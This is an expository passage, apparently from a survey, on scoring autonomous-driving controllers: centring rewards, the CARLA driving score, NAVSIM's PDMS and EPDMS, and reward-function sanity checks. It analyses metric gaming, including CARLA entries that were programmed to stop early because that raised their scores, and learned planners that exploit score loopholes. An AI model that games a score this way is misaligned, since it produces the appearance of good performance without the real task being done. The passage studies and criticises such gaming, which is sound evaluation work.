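*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measures lateral deviation as the distance from the car to the nearest point on the path that a human driver took in the same scene. It compares a controller trained purely by self-play with one that also had to stay close to a model of human driving fitted to as little as 30 minutes of recordings.

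| Measure | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral deviation | 2.39 m | 1.27 m |
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Runs that left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The human data nearly halved the lateral deviation and reduced collisions, but the second controller left the road more often. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute much of the first controller's deviation to swerving around other vehicles. One reason to report both lateral deviation and how often a controller leaves the road is that a controller can be closer to the human path on average and still run over the road edge more often.

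Even 1.27 m is large compared with the 0.85 m of space on each side of a car in the example lane, but a large deviation doesn't necessarily mean poor driving. If the human changed lanes and the controller reasonably stayed in its lane, the deviation would be about 3.5 m for the rest of the run. The definition can also add a small error because it uses the nearest recorded point instead of the line between points. At 15 m/s and ten recordings per second, the points are 1.5 m apart, so a car exactly on the human's path could still be up to 0.75 m from the nearest one.

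### The case against rewarding centring

Many reward functions include a term for staying near the centre of the lane. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) uses a term that starts at 1 and falls with the heading error and with the offset divided by half the lane width. In the example lane, Steady would get 1 per step and Inside would get 0.54. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards progress along the centreline and deducts the offset divided by the lane width.

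Under the first version, Parked would receive the full reward at every step, so Saleem and Kim need a separate penalty for idling. Under the second, doubling the speed of a car that drives off-centre halves its total penalty over the same road, because it takes half as many steps.

The main objection to either version is that it prescribes how to drive instead of an outcome. In racing, this slows the car. Jaritz and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a rally game with a reward that fell with distance from the middle of the track. Their cars stayed near the middle and so missed the fastest line through the bends.

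On public roads, good drivers also leave the centre when they have a reason. For example, a cyclist 0.6 m wide might ride with the wheels 0.5 m from the edge of the example lane. A centred car would pass with a gap of 5 cm. To leave 1.5 m, a common legal minimum, the car has to move over by 1.45 m, which takes it 0.6 m across the marking on the other side. A centring score would give the dangerous centred pass full marks and penalise the car for moving over to a safe distance.

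Khanzada and Kwon's overtaking test shows the same conflict. On new routes, a version trained only on the sparse reward had the smallest mean offset, 0.41 m, and the fewest lane crossings, but it never completed an overtake. The only version with a success rate meaningfully above zero, at 6%, had a mean offset of 0.50 m and about 60% more crossings than the sparse-reward version. Overtaking requires a car to leave its lane, so ranking controllers by lane position would favour the one that never overtook.

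Distelzweig and colleagues' results on interPlan, a set of 80 hand-designed traffic situations, support the same conclusion. PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, scored 100 for driving in the right direction but only 45 for progress along the route. The self-play controller scored 61 for direction and 70 for progress. Both had total scores of about 42. Some of the self-play controller's wrong-way driving may have been necessary to get past obstacles, but it is impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

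Human drivers don't keep exactly to the centre of the lane, and many cut bends when the road is clear. SMART, which learned from recorded traffic, averaged about 0.34 m from the nearest centreline, compared with 0.06 m for the rule-based lane follower. This is only indirect evidence about human drivers, because SMART's own errors probably account for some of the difference.

### The case for it

The objection is convincing for racing but weaker for public roads, where lane position affects safety even in runs where nothing goes wrong. A car that points one degree away from the road's direction at 10 m/s drifts sideways at about 0.17 m/s. At that rate, Steady would take nearly five seconds to reach the marking, long enough to correct the error, while Inside would take 0.3 s. Other road users also rely on cars staying in a predictable place, for example when they meet one in a narrow bend.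 A hundred clean runs may not include an oncoming lorry at the wrong moment, so the collision count can't be relied on to reveal this risk.

Rewarding centring may also have little effect on speed or safety. Distelzweig and colleagues trained another self-play controller with adjustable reward weights, then set only the centring weight to zero. The car's mean distance from the centreline rose from 0.42 m to 0.47 m, while its speed hardly changed and its rates of collisions and leaving the road changed by only 0.2 percentage points. The small increase in distance suggests that other parts of the reward, such as alignment with the lane, were already keeping the car near the centre.

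Safety depends on the space around the car. Distance from the centreline is a good proxy for that space on an empty road but a poor one next to a cyclist.

### Compromises

The simplest compromise is a dead band, a zone around the centreline in which the offset doesn't count:

penalty = larger of 0 and |e| − b

With b = 0.3 m, a car can wander slightly without losing points, while Inside is penalised for 0.5 m. A controller that tries to shorten its path will probably use the whole band, but on the example route this saves less than 4 m, compared with Inside's 10 m. Basing the band on clearance is better than using a fixed offset, because wide vehicles then get a narrower band. However, a dead band doesn't help with the cyclist, because the car that moves over by 1.45 m is still penalised for 1.15 m.

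A reference line that depends on the situation can solve this. In a simulator, the scoring software has the cyclist's position and can move the line over or suspend the measure until the car has passed. BehaviorBench does a basic version of this by using the closest lane, so a car that changes lanes loses points only during the change. The adjustable controller's reward goes slightly further, with a preferred position up to 0.5 m to either side of the centreline, although the benchmark's three standard driving styles all set this to zero. Each exception added to the rules is another situation the designer has to anticipate. The reference must also come from outside the controller. If it is the controller's own planned path, Inside can plan to cut every bend, follow the plan exactly and have an offset of zero.

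Comparing the car's path with a human driver's avoids writing these rules by hand, because a person who moved over for a cyclist has already shown where the car should go. But the comparison also treats the person's bad habits as correct. If the human cut the bend as Inside does, Inside would have a deviation of zero and Steady would have a deviation of 0.8 m. Recordings of many drivers on the same bend would give a range of normal positions, and the score could then penalise only cars outside that range. The nine-second recordings that Cornelisse and colleagues used provide only one human path for each scene.

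## Combining the measures into one score

Each controller in the example has a collision-free rate, a speed, a route completion and a position in its lane. To rank them by one number, the designer has to decide how much of one measure to give up for more of another. Every formula that combines the measures implies such a decision, even if nobody made it deliberately.

### Sums, products and gates

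A weighted sum gives each measure a weight and adds the results. The measures must first be on the same scale, for example by dividing progress per second by 20 m/s, the highest value in the example:

score = w × collision-free rate + (1 − w) × (progress per second / 20)

A product multiplies the measures. A gate multiplies the whole score by zero if the controller misses a threshold, and by one otherwise.

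| Rule | Hasty | Inside | Steady | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.753 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum, 80% of the weight on collisions | 0.68 | 0.901 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Product | 12 | 10.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Progress per second, with a gate at 99% collision-free | 0 | 10.1 | 10 | 0 |
| The same, with a second gate at 0.3 m of clearance | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With equal weights, Hasty ranks first. An extra 1 m/s adds 0.025 to the score and an extra percentage point of collision-free runs adds 0.005, so a controller that drives 1 m/s faster can crash in five more runs out of 100 and still get the same score. Few designers would knowingly accept that trade. Steady outranks Hasty once w exceeds 0.56, and Parked also outranks Hasty once w exceeds 0.71.

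The scale can affect the ranking as much as the weights. If a fifth controller entered at 40 m/s and the designer divided speeds by 40 instead of 20, Hasty's score would drop to 0.55 and Steady's to 0.625, so Steady would rank above Hasty although neither had changed. Using a fixed reference speed avoids this.

The product gives Parked a score of zero, which a sum can't do as long as standing still earns points for safety. But it still ranks Hasty first, because doubling the speed raises the product unless the collision-free rate falls by half or more. Squaring the collision-free rate before multiplying would reduce Hasty's score to 7.2.

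A gate removes Hasty however fast it drives, but results near the threshold depend on chance. A controller that crashes in 1% of runs on average would fail the 99% gate in about 26% of 100-run tests, and one that crashes in 2% would pass in about 40%.

Inside ranks above Steady in the first four rows because neither measure depends on lane position. Changing the weights can't fix that. Steady ranks first only in the fifth row, which adds a measure of clearance.

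### The CARLA driving score

CARLA's main measure is a product. For each route,

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

The penalty starts at 1. In versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the leaderboard, each infraction multiplies it by a factor. *LangProp* (2024), which used the 2020 leaderboard software, lists the five original factors. CARLA kept these for version 2.0 and added some new ones. In version 2.1, each infraction instead adds penalty points, and the penalty is 1 / (1 + total points).

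| Infraction | Factor, version 2.0 | Points, version 2.1 | Share kept after one infraction, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 59% |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 63% |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71% |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71% |
| Scenario time-out | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71% |
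| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80% |

Both versions also penalise slow driving. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6 in version 2.0 and 80 / 2.1 = 38.1 in version 2.1. A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount in both versions, but repeated infractions lower it less in version 2.1. After ten vehicle collisions, a car keeps 0.6% of its score in version 2.0 and 12.5% in version 2.1.

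Multiplying the factors drew few complaints while routes were short. According to *LLM4AD* (2024), version 1.0 has 76 routes totalling just over 170 km, or about 2.2 km each. The validation routes of version 2.0 average 12.4 km, with around 100 traffic situations each. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre would keep 33% of its score on a 2.2 km route and 0.2% on a 12.4 km route.

*Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024), which describes an entry to the version 2.0 challenge, warns that scores from the first two versions are not comparable because the newer scenarios are harder. The longer routes are a second reason.

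### The best place to stop

On a long route, each extra kilometre adds a little route completion and multiplies the whole score by another penalty. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out where a car should stop to get the highest score. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction of it that the car drives, and I the factor by which an average kilometre multiplies the penalty. The expected score is then

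score = 100 × x × I^(xL)

Its slope is 100 × I^(xL) × (1 + xL × ln I). For any I below 1, ln I is negative, so the slope starts out positive and reaches zero at

x = −1 / (L × ln I)

Beyond that point the score falls. Multiplying both sides by L gives the best distance, −1 / ln I, which doesn't depend on the length of the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 and L = 10.295 km for their own controller, TF++, so x = 0.115 and the car would score highest by stopping after 1.18 km.

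| Distance driven | Route completion | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4.9% | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| 1.18 km | 11.5% | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| 3 km | 29% | 0.08 | 2.3 |
| 5 km | 49% | 0.015 | 0.7 |
| 10.295 km | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

On a route of this length, finishing gives the highest score only if I is at least 0.907. That corresponds to roughly one vehicle collision every 5 km, and any car that crashes more often scores higher by stopping early.

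Because I and L were only estimates, Zimmerlin and colleagues programmed the car to stop after 1.5 km. They tested two versions of TF++, one trained without data from the test town, on the official validation routes.

| Training data | Stops early | Route completion | Average penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
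| Without the test town | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Without the test town | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early raised the first version's score more than fivefold, even though it drove only a sixth of the distance. The measured score without stopping is well above the predicted 0.02, partly because the formula assumes every kilometre incurs the same penalty. In practice, a few routes go much better than the rest and contribute most of the average score.

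The same trick worked on the secret test routes, where TF++ scored 5.6 with a route completion of 11.8%. In the results that Zimmerlin and colleagues list, only CarLLaVA did better, with a score of 6.9 and a completion of 18.1%. *CarLLaVA* (2024) states that its car also stopped after a set distance. The car waited until its steering was nearly straight, so that it wouldn't stop in a junction where other vehicles might hit it.

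Zimmerlin and colleagues infer from the low completion figures that every good entry stopped early, deliberately or not. The figures are weaker evidence for the other entries, since a car that crashes and gets stuck also has a low completion. But the CARLA organisers confirmed the general practice when they announced version 2.1, writing that participants had worked out that ending a route after a certain percentage scored better than trying to finish it. They called such strategies contrary to the spirit of the leaderboard because the task became finding the best moment to stop.

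### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score, which uses the rate of infractions instead of their number:

normalised score = route completion × I

I is again the average penalty factor per kilometre. If infractions come at a constant rate, I stays the same however far the car drives, so the score rises linearly with distance and is highest at the end of the route. This formula gives higher scores than the original, so its penalty factors are also five times smaller (0.12 instead of 0.60 for a vehicle collision) to keep the results in a similar range. TF++ scored 4.94 without early stopping. With early stopping it would score about 2, based on the reported route completion and penalty rate. The normalised score therefore reverses the order of the two versions.

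CARLA chose the other formula, 1 / (1 + total points), and introduced it in March 2025. If a car collects W points over a whole route at a constant rate, its score after a fraction x is

score = 100 × x / (1 + W × x)

The slope of this curve is 100 / (1 + W × x)², which is always positive, so driving further always raises the score, though the gain may be small. With W = 10, the score is 5.0 after a tenth of the route, 8.3 at halfway and 9.1 at the end, so the second half adds less than one point. CARLA describes the new penalty as linear, but only the total in the denominator grows linearly, and the score flattens out.

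Stopping can still pay if the road ahead is harder than the road behind. Suppose a car has W₁ points at halfway and expects W₂ more in the second half. Finishing is worth it only if

W₂ < 1 + W₁

A good car with 0.5 points at halfway should stop only if it predicts more than 1.5 in the second half, three times as many as in the first. A poor car with 5 points should stop if it predicts more than 6, so the second half need only be slightly harder. Early stopping is therefore still most useful to the controllers that used it before. The normalised score has the same weakness, since a hard stretch raises the average rate of infractions for the whole drive. To exploit this, a controller would have to predict where the hard stretches are, which is harder than stopping after a fixed distance.

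The penalty points also affect which behaviour scores best after a crash. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed that their planner, PlanT 2.0, often kept accelerating after a collision because its training data contained no crashes. They point out that this unrealistic behaviour can raise the score, since it may free the car to resume the route. Waiting for the simulator to clear the traffic carries a penalty of 0.4 points, less than the 0.7 for hitting another vehicle. But the simulator takes four minutes to clear the traffic, and CARLA ends the route if a car takes no action for three minutes.

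*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos et al., 2026) tested TF++ under the version 2.1 formula without early stopping. TF++ scored 4.44 with a route completion of 39.3% in a town missing from its training data. The comparable version 2.0 result above is 1.08 with a route completion of 50.2%. The car completed less of the route but scored about four times as high, so the increase comes largely from the formula. CARLA advises against comparing results from the two versions.

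Koran and colleagues then gave TF++ an extra signal that warns of likely collisions, and compared a briefly retrained version with one trained from scratch. The version trained from scratch covered more of the route (46.4% against 41.9%) and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre (1.58 against 1.61), but its driving score was lower (4.88 against 5.07). Koran and colleagues attribute the lower score to other infractions. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the example shows that a car can do better on both progress and collisions and still score lower overall.

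### Short and long routes

PlanT 2.0 has results on three CARLA tests with very different route lengths. The comparison includes PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert program it learned from.

| Test | Average route | Formula | PlanT 2.0 | PDM-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 150 m | Driving score | 92.4 | 97.0 |
| Longest6 v2 | 1.5 km | Driving score | 74.7 | 73 |
| Official validation routes | 12.4 km | Normalised score | 28.6 | 61.6 |

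The differences between rows in the PlanT column cannot be attributed to distance alone, because the last row uses a different formula and Longest6 v2 leaves out the newer, harder situations. Gerstenecker and colleagues used the normalised score on the long routes because the ordinary score becomes erratic there.

A rough calculation shows how much the formula matters. Each Bench2Drive route has one difficult situation, and PlanT 2.0 failed to get full marks on about 16% of routes. A validation route has about 100 such situations, so the same failure rate would produce about 16 failures. If each failure were a collision with one vehicle and the car still finished the route, it would score 0.03 under version 2.0, 8 under version 2.1 and 6 under the normalised formula. The actual score of 28.6 suggests that PlanT 2.0 made fewer or less serious mistakes.

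On Longest6 v2, the planner scored slightly higher than its teacher, PDM-Lite, even though the planner left at least one route unfinished and hit at least one pedestrian, and PDM-Lite did neither. The total score doesn't show these failures.

Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which counts a run as a success only if its driving score is 100. PlanT 2.0 had a higher driving score (92.4 against 91.9) but a lower success rate (83.8% against 85.4%) than Think2Drive, a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Both gaps are within the variation between training repeats. The two measures can disagree because a run with a missed stop sign and a run with a pedestrian collision both count as failures in the success rate, while the driving score gives both partial credit.

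### PDMS

NAVSIM's Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) combines gates with a weighted sum. The score for one scene is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is the score for at-fault collisions, and DAC shows whether the car stayed within the drivable area. EP stands for ego progress and TTC for the time-to-collision test. C, the comfort score, is 1 if acceleration, jolting and turning stay within the limits of normal human driving.

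The benchmark averages the result over all scenes and multiplies the average by 100. We can apply this scoring to the example by cutting each run into four-second scenes, the length NAVSIM uses. Hasty's 4,000 seconds of driving make 1,000 scenes, and 40 of them contain a crash.

| Speed of the rule-based planner | Hasty | Inside | Steady | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 96 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
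| 12.5 m/s | 96 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 58 |

Hasty fails two trips in five but scores 96, because a crash ruins the score for only one short scene. Parked gets 7/12 of the available marks because it is safe and comfortable while standing still. If the rule-based planner drives at 12.5 m/s, Steady's ego progress is only 0.8 and it ranks below Hasty.

The formula makes it possible to calculate how much risk that extra progress is worth. In an otherwise perfect scene, a car with an ego progress of 0.8 scores

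(5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.917

Driving faster could raise this score from 0.917 to 1. If the faster plan has a probability q of scoring zero, from a collision or from leaving the road, its expected score is 1 − q, which is higher than 0.917 as long as q is below 0.083. A controller that maximises the average score would therefore choose the faster plan even if it added up to 8.3% extra risk of a zero in that scene. At that rate, a car would fail about once every 48 seconds of driving. A gain of 2.4 points in ego progress offsets each percentage point of extra risk.

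A gate sets a scene's score to zero after one failure, but the final score is an average over thousands of scenes, so higher scores in other scenes can offset the failure. A gate therefore puts safety first less strictly than it appears to. The penalty is also the same for scraping the side of a parked truck as for a fatal crash, except that NAVSIM gives half marks after hitting a single static object.

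Published results contain such trade-offs. *VAULT* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that proposes 1,024 paths and picks the one with the best predicted score. The paper compares this planner with the recorded human drivers and with two reduced versions, which learned from a single example path per scene.

| Measure | Human driver | VAULT | Only the human's path as an example | Only one high-scoring path as an example |
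|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions (NC) | 100 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 100 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Ego progress (EP) | 87.5 | 92.9 | 91.8 | 93.0 |
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | 100 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| Comfort (C) | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| PDMS | 94.8 | 94.6 | 93.9 | 93.8 |

VAULT comes within 0.2 points of the human total although it is worse on everything except progress. Its lead of 5.4 points in ego progress is worth about 2.3 points of PDMS, which offsets most of what it loses on the other measures. The two reduced versions have almost the same total, but the second loses about 30% more on at-fault collisions and makes up the difference through progress, which matters when choosing a planner for a real car.

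The human's safety scores are perfect partly because of how NAVSIM's designers selected the scenes, so the gap between VAULT and a human could be smaller on ordinary roads. Even so, an NC of 99.0 means at least one at-fault collision per 100 four-second scenes. A total score close to the human's is therefore not evidence that the planner drives as safely as a person.

### What EPDMS adds

The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *WA-JEPA*, give the formula for one scene as

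NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

The two new gates are driving direction compliance (DDC) and traffic light compliance (TLC). DDC falls when the car drives against the direction of its lane, by an amount that depends on how serious the violation is. TLC is zero if the car crosses a stop line at a red light.

The weighted part adds lane keeping (LK), which checks whether the car stays within its lane. Two comfort measures replace the old one. History comfort (HC) includes the car's motion just before the plan begins, so a plan that starts with a jerk scores lower. Extended comfort (EC) compares the car's motion in two related scenes and penalises sharp differences.

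The extra terms reduce ego progress from 5/12 to 5/16 of the weighted part. Raising the progress score from 0.8 to 1 now increases the score of an otherwise perfect scene from 0.9375 to 1, so the acceptable extra risk drops from 8.3% to 6.25%. However, Parked's score rises from 58 to 69, because a stationary car also passes the new lane and comfort tests. Lane keeping makes up only an eighth of the weighted part, so a car that failed it in every scene could still score 87.5.

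The first stage of the test uses recorded scenes, and the second uses synthetic follow-up scenes. The benchmark multiplies the two scores, so a controller that scores 90 in both stages ends up with 81.

EPDMS also has a human-driver filter. If the recorded human scored zero on a measure in a scene, the tested car gets full marks for that measure. For example, a human may have crossed into the oncoming lane to pass a parked truck, and a controller that does the same shouldn't score zero for the whole scene. The filter also cancels penalties caused by misplaced bounding boxes in the data. It applies only in the recorded scenes, and to every measure except extended comfort.

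The filter is a crude solution because it depends on which measure the human failed, not on why. If the human appeared to hit a misplaced box on the left, the filter also removes the penalty for a controller that drives into a real car on the right in the same scene. If the human ran a red light, the controller can also run it without penalty.

### One correction, two sets of scores

The first version of the evaluation software applied this filter incorrectly. The corrected version recalculates both the gates and the weighted part after filtering. Papers now mark results from the first version as EPDMS* and corrected ones as EPDMS. The table combines results from Wang, Xiang and colleagues and Xing and colleagues.

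| Driver | EPDMS* (original) | EPDMS (corrected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 90.3 | 94.5 | 4.2 |
| VAULT | 88.3 | 91.2 | 2.9 |
| WA-JEPA | 88.0 | 91.7 | 3.7 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 86.7 | 90.1 | 3.4 |
| DriveFuture | 86.4 | 89.9 | 3.5 |
| CoWorld-VLA | 86.2 | 90.0 | 3.8 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 2.0 |

The correction added 2 to 4 points, more than the gap between most of these planners, and changed their order. VAULT is ahead of WA-JEPA in the original column but behind it in the corrected one, and DriveFuture and CoWorld-VLA also swap places. As Xing and colleagues say of their own planner, the increase comes from a change in scoring, not from better driving.

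Original and corrected scores can easily be mixed up. Wang, Xiang and colleagues list the planner DiffusionDrive with a corrected score of 84.5, while Xing and colleagues give it 84.7 before the correction and 88.2 after. The 84.5 is probably an original score that someone copied into the corrected column. Until all older planners have been rescored, a comparison is only safe if it names the software version.

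The leaders also reach their totals in different ways. On NAVSIM's second version, VAULT scores 92.1 for ego progress and 76.2 for extended comfort, while WA-JEPA scores 87.8 and 88.1. VAULT's lead in progress is worth about 1.3 points and WA-JEPA's lead in comfort about 1.5, so they roughly cancel out in the total, even though a passenger would notice the difference between the two rides.

### Rank-ordered rules

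Putting the measures in order of importance avoids the need for weights. The first measure decides the ranking, the second only breaks ties in the first, and so on. In the example, the order could be collisions, route completion, clearance from the lane marking, then speed. Hasty comes last on collisions, where the other three tie. Parked comes third because it does worst of those three on route completion. Steady and Inside tie there too, but Steady has better clearance, so it ranks first. With this method, speed can't make up for a collision, as it could in PDMS.

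Applied strictly, this rule would rank Parked above Steady if Steady had a single collision in 100 runs. The designer can prevent this by first excluding any controller that doesn't complete, say, 90% of the route.

A difference of one collision may also be due to chance, so it is reasonable to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose controllers A, B and C have 2, 5 and 8 collisions and drive at 8, 10 and 12 m/s, and the rule treats differences of up to four collisions as a tie. B then beats A on speed, C beats B on speed, and A beats C on collisions, so no controller ranks first. Fixed classes, such as 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 collisions, prevent this but bring back the sharp threshold of a gate.

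### Reporting the measures separately

A paper can also leave the measures in separate columns. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, do this and add two products. They report collision rate, route completion and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), using 137 ordinary scenes and 20 dangerous ones in which another vehicle gets in the way. One of their products is

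safety-weighted route completion = route completion in ordinary scenes × (1 − collision rate in dangerous scenes)

A car that completes 90% of its ordinary routes and crashes in half of the dangerous scenes scores 45%, as does a car that completes 50% of the routes and crashes in a tenth of the scenes. A reader needs the separate columns to tell the two cars apart. The other product multiplies the collision-free rates of the two sets of scenes. It doesn't include progress, so a car that barely moved could score well as long as nothing hit it.

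Listing measures in separate columns often doesn't show which controller is best. One controller is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On collisions, progress per second and clearance, Steady clearly beats Parked, but not Hasty, which is faster, or Inside, which is slightly faster. Readers still have to decide which measure matters most, and authors may be tempted to emphasise the one where their own system leads.

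Publishing a total together with its parts is a reasonable compromise, since readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. If the total is a product of its parts, however, they need the result of every run. Koran and colleagues report an average route completion of 39.3% and an average penalty of 0.182 for TF++. These multiply to 7.2, but the actual driving score is 4.44, because the car collects the most penalties on the routes where it gets furthest.

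## Checking a score before relying on it

A score can look sensible and still rank the wrong controller first. Before using one to rank or train controllers, a designer can test it on scripted drivers, check the formula for common mistakes, compare its rankings with human judgement and with results from harder driving tests, and vary its settings.

### Scripted drivers

A scripted driver is a short program with one deliberate fault. Hasty, Inside and Parked are three of the five in the set. The other two are Crawler, which keeps to the middle of the lane at 5 m/s and finishes just within the 200 s limit, and Quitter, which drives like Steady for 500 m and then stops for good.

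Take a simple score that gives a run 100 points for reaching the destination, −50 for a crash and 0 for anything else.

| Driver | Outcome of 100 runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | All finish | 100 |
| Inside | All finish | 100 |
| Crawler | All finish | 100 |
| Hasty | 60 finish, 40 crash | 40 |
| Parked | None finish | 0 |
| Quitter | None finish | 0 |

No driver beats Steady, but Inside and Crawler tie with it, so the score needs measures of lane position and time. Hasty's 40 points are also a bad sign, because a car that crashes in 40% of its runs ranks above one that stays parked.

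Quitter looks harmless here only because Steady never makes a mistake. Under CARLA's version 2.0 formula, stopping early raised a driver's score only if the driver would otherwise have kept incurring penalties, so the test set should include copies of the intended driver that make mistakes at a realistic rate.

Scripted drivers can also expose parts of a score that barely distinguish between planners. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of NAVSIM and its leaderboard of difficult scenes. One baseline keeps its speed and direction whatever happens. Its total is only 11.4, against 56.6 for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, so the total correctly ranks it much lower. But it scores 99.3 out of 100 for obeying traffic lights in the recorded scenes, although it ignores them, probably because few of those scenes contain a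 red light that the car could run. Every other planner scores between 99.3 and 100 on this measure, so it barely affects the ranking.

### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions, most of which also work for scores.

| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The score rewards a way of driving as well as its results |
| Preference ordering | The score ranks one run above another that people agree is better |
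| Indifference point | The score accepts more risk than people would |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained controllers share a bad habit that raises the score |
| Missing attributes | Something that matters has no effect on the score |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until one learning program behaved well |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward function, the discount for later rewards, the rules for ending a run or the length of a step |

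A score that fails any of the top four checks is definitely flawed, but failing any of the bottom four is only a reason to examine it more closely.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail with help from their authors. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the results reflect early practice.

### Rewarding a way of driving

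Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help, usually to speed up learning. Thirteen of the 19 papers did this, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the lane centre, overtaking or steering straight. Such rewards can discourage good driving in some situations. For example, the penalty for changing lanes used in one paper discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

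Any score with several terms involves trade-offs, but Knox and colleagues argue that trade-offs between real outcomes differ from those involving a shaping reward. A reward for saving fuel might make a car slower to accelerate out of danger. With the right weights, however, avoiding a collision is worth far more than saving fuel, so the car accelerates. A shaping reward doesn't measure anything people want for its own sake, so a controller can collect more of it while driving worse.

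The remedy is to define the true score separately and use a form of shaping that provably does not change which controllers are best. Eight of the ten papers examined closely used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the line between methods and outcomes isn't always clear. Distance from the lane centre describes how the car drives, but clearance from oncoming traffic is arguably an outcome.

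### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The ordering check needs two runs, one of which is obviously better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

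Two of the seven show how this happens. The reward function from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA gave one point per metre of progress and deducted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashed halfway would earn about 500 points, while a parked car would earn none. In a 2019 paper, a crash lost the car 10 points, about what it earned in 0.2 seconds of driving at 5 m/s. In both cases the crash also ended the run, so the car lost any later points, but it still scored higher than if it had stayed parked.

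The same check reveals a weakness in route completion. Knox and colleagues imagine one service that always drops its passengers off halfway and another that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. They would much prefer the service that cancels, though both have an average route completion of 50%.

### How much risk a score accepts

The two reward functions that passed the ordering check could still be too tolerant of crashes, because the check compares a certain crash with a certain safe outcome. An indifference point takes the probability of a crash into account. It is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

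score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

For the simple score above, this gives 0 = 100 × p − 50 × (1 − p), so p = 1/3. A car that completes one trip in three and crashes halfway through the other two scores the same as a parked car.

Knox and colleagues convert the result into a distance:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

For every crash, the car makes p / (1 − p) successful trips, which is half a trip here. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives one route length per crash, so the break-even rate is one crash per 10 km on a 10 km route and one per kilometre on the example's 1 km route. Hasty crashes less often than that, once every 2 km, so it ranks above Parked.

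The simple score is a reduced version of a reward function from a 2020 paper in the survey. The full version also deducts 50 points for running out of time. A parked car that runs out of time loses as much as a car that crashes, so driving is worthwhile even with a tiny chance of success.

A designer can also start with an acceptable crash rate and work out the penalty. If success is worth 100 points and staying parked is worth 0, the penalty has to be

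penalty = 100 × (km per crash / route length − 0.5)

The human drivers in the IIHS comparison had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one per 396,000 km. To break even at that rate on a 10 km route, the crash penalty would have to be about 4 million points. That is probably stricter than necessary, since most people would still drive if their risk were somewhat above average, but 50 points is far below a realistic value.

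Knox and colleagues used a much lower standard, the estimated crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would rank driving above parking for a controller that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. That function deducted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a crash at v metres per second, so a penalty that looks large can still be too small.

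Knox and colleagues made a rough estimate of the teenagers' crash rate by multiplying the rate for the whole age group by 37. Also, one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough that the comparison would hold even if the estimate were far off.

Expressing every term in dollars is one way to avoid arbitrary weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a completed ride were worth $20, one death would offset the value of 580,000 rides. Knox and colleagues suggest this approach but don't build a complete reward function with it.

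### Do heavy penalties stop a car from learning?

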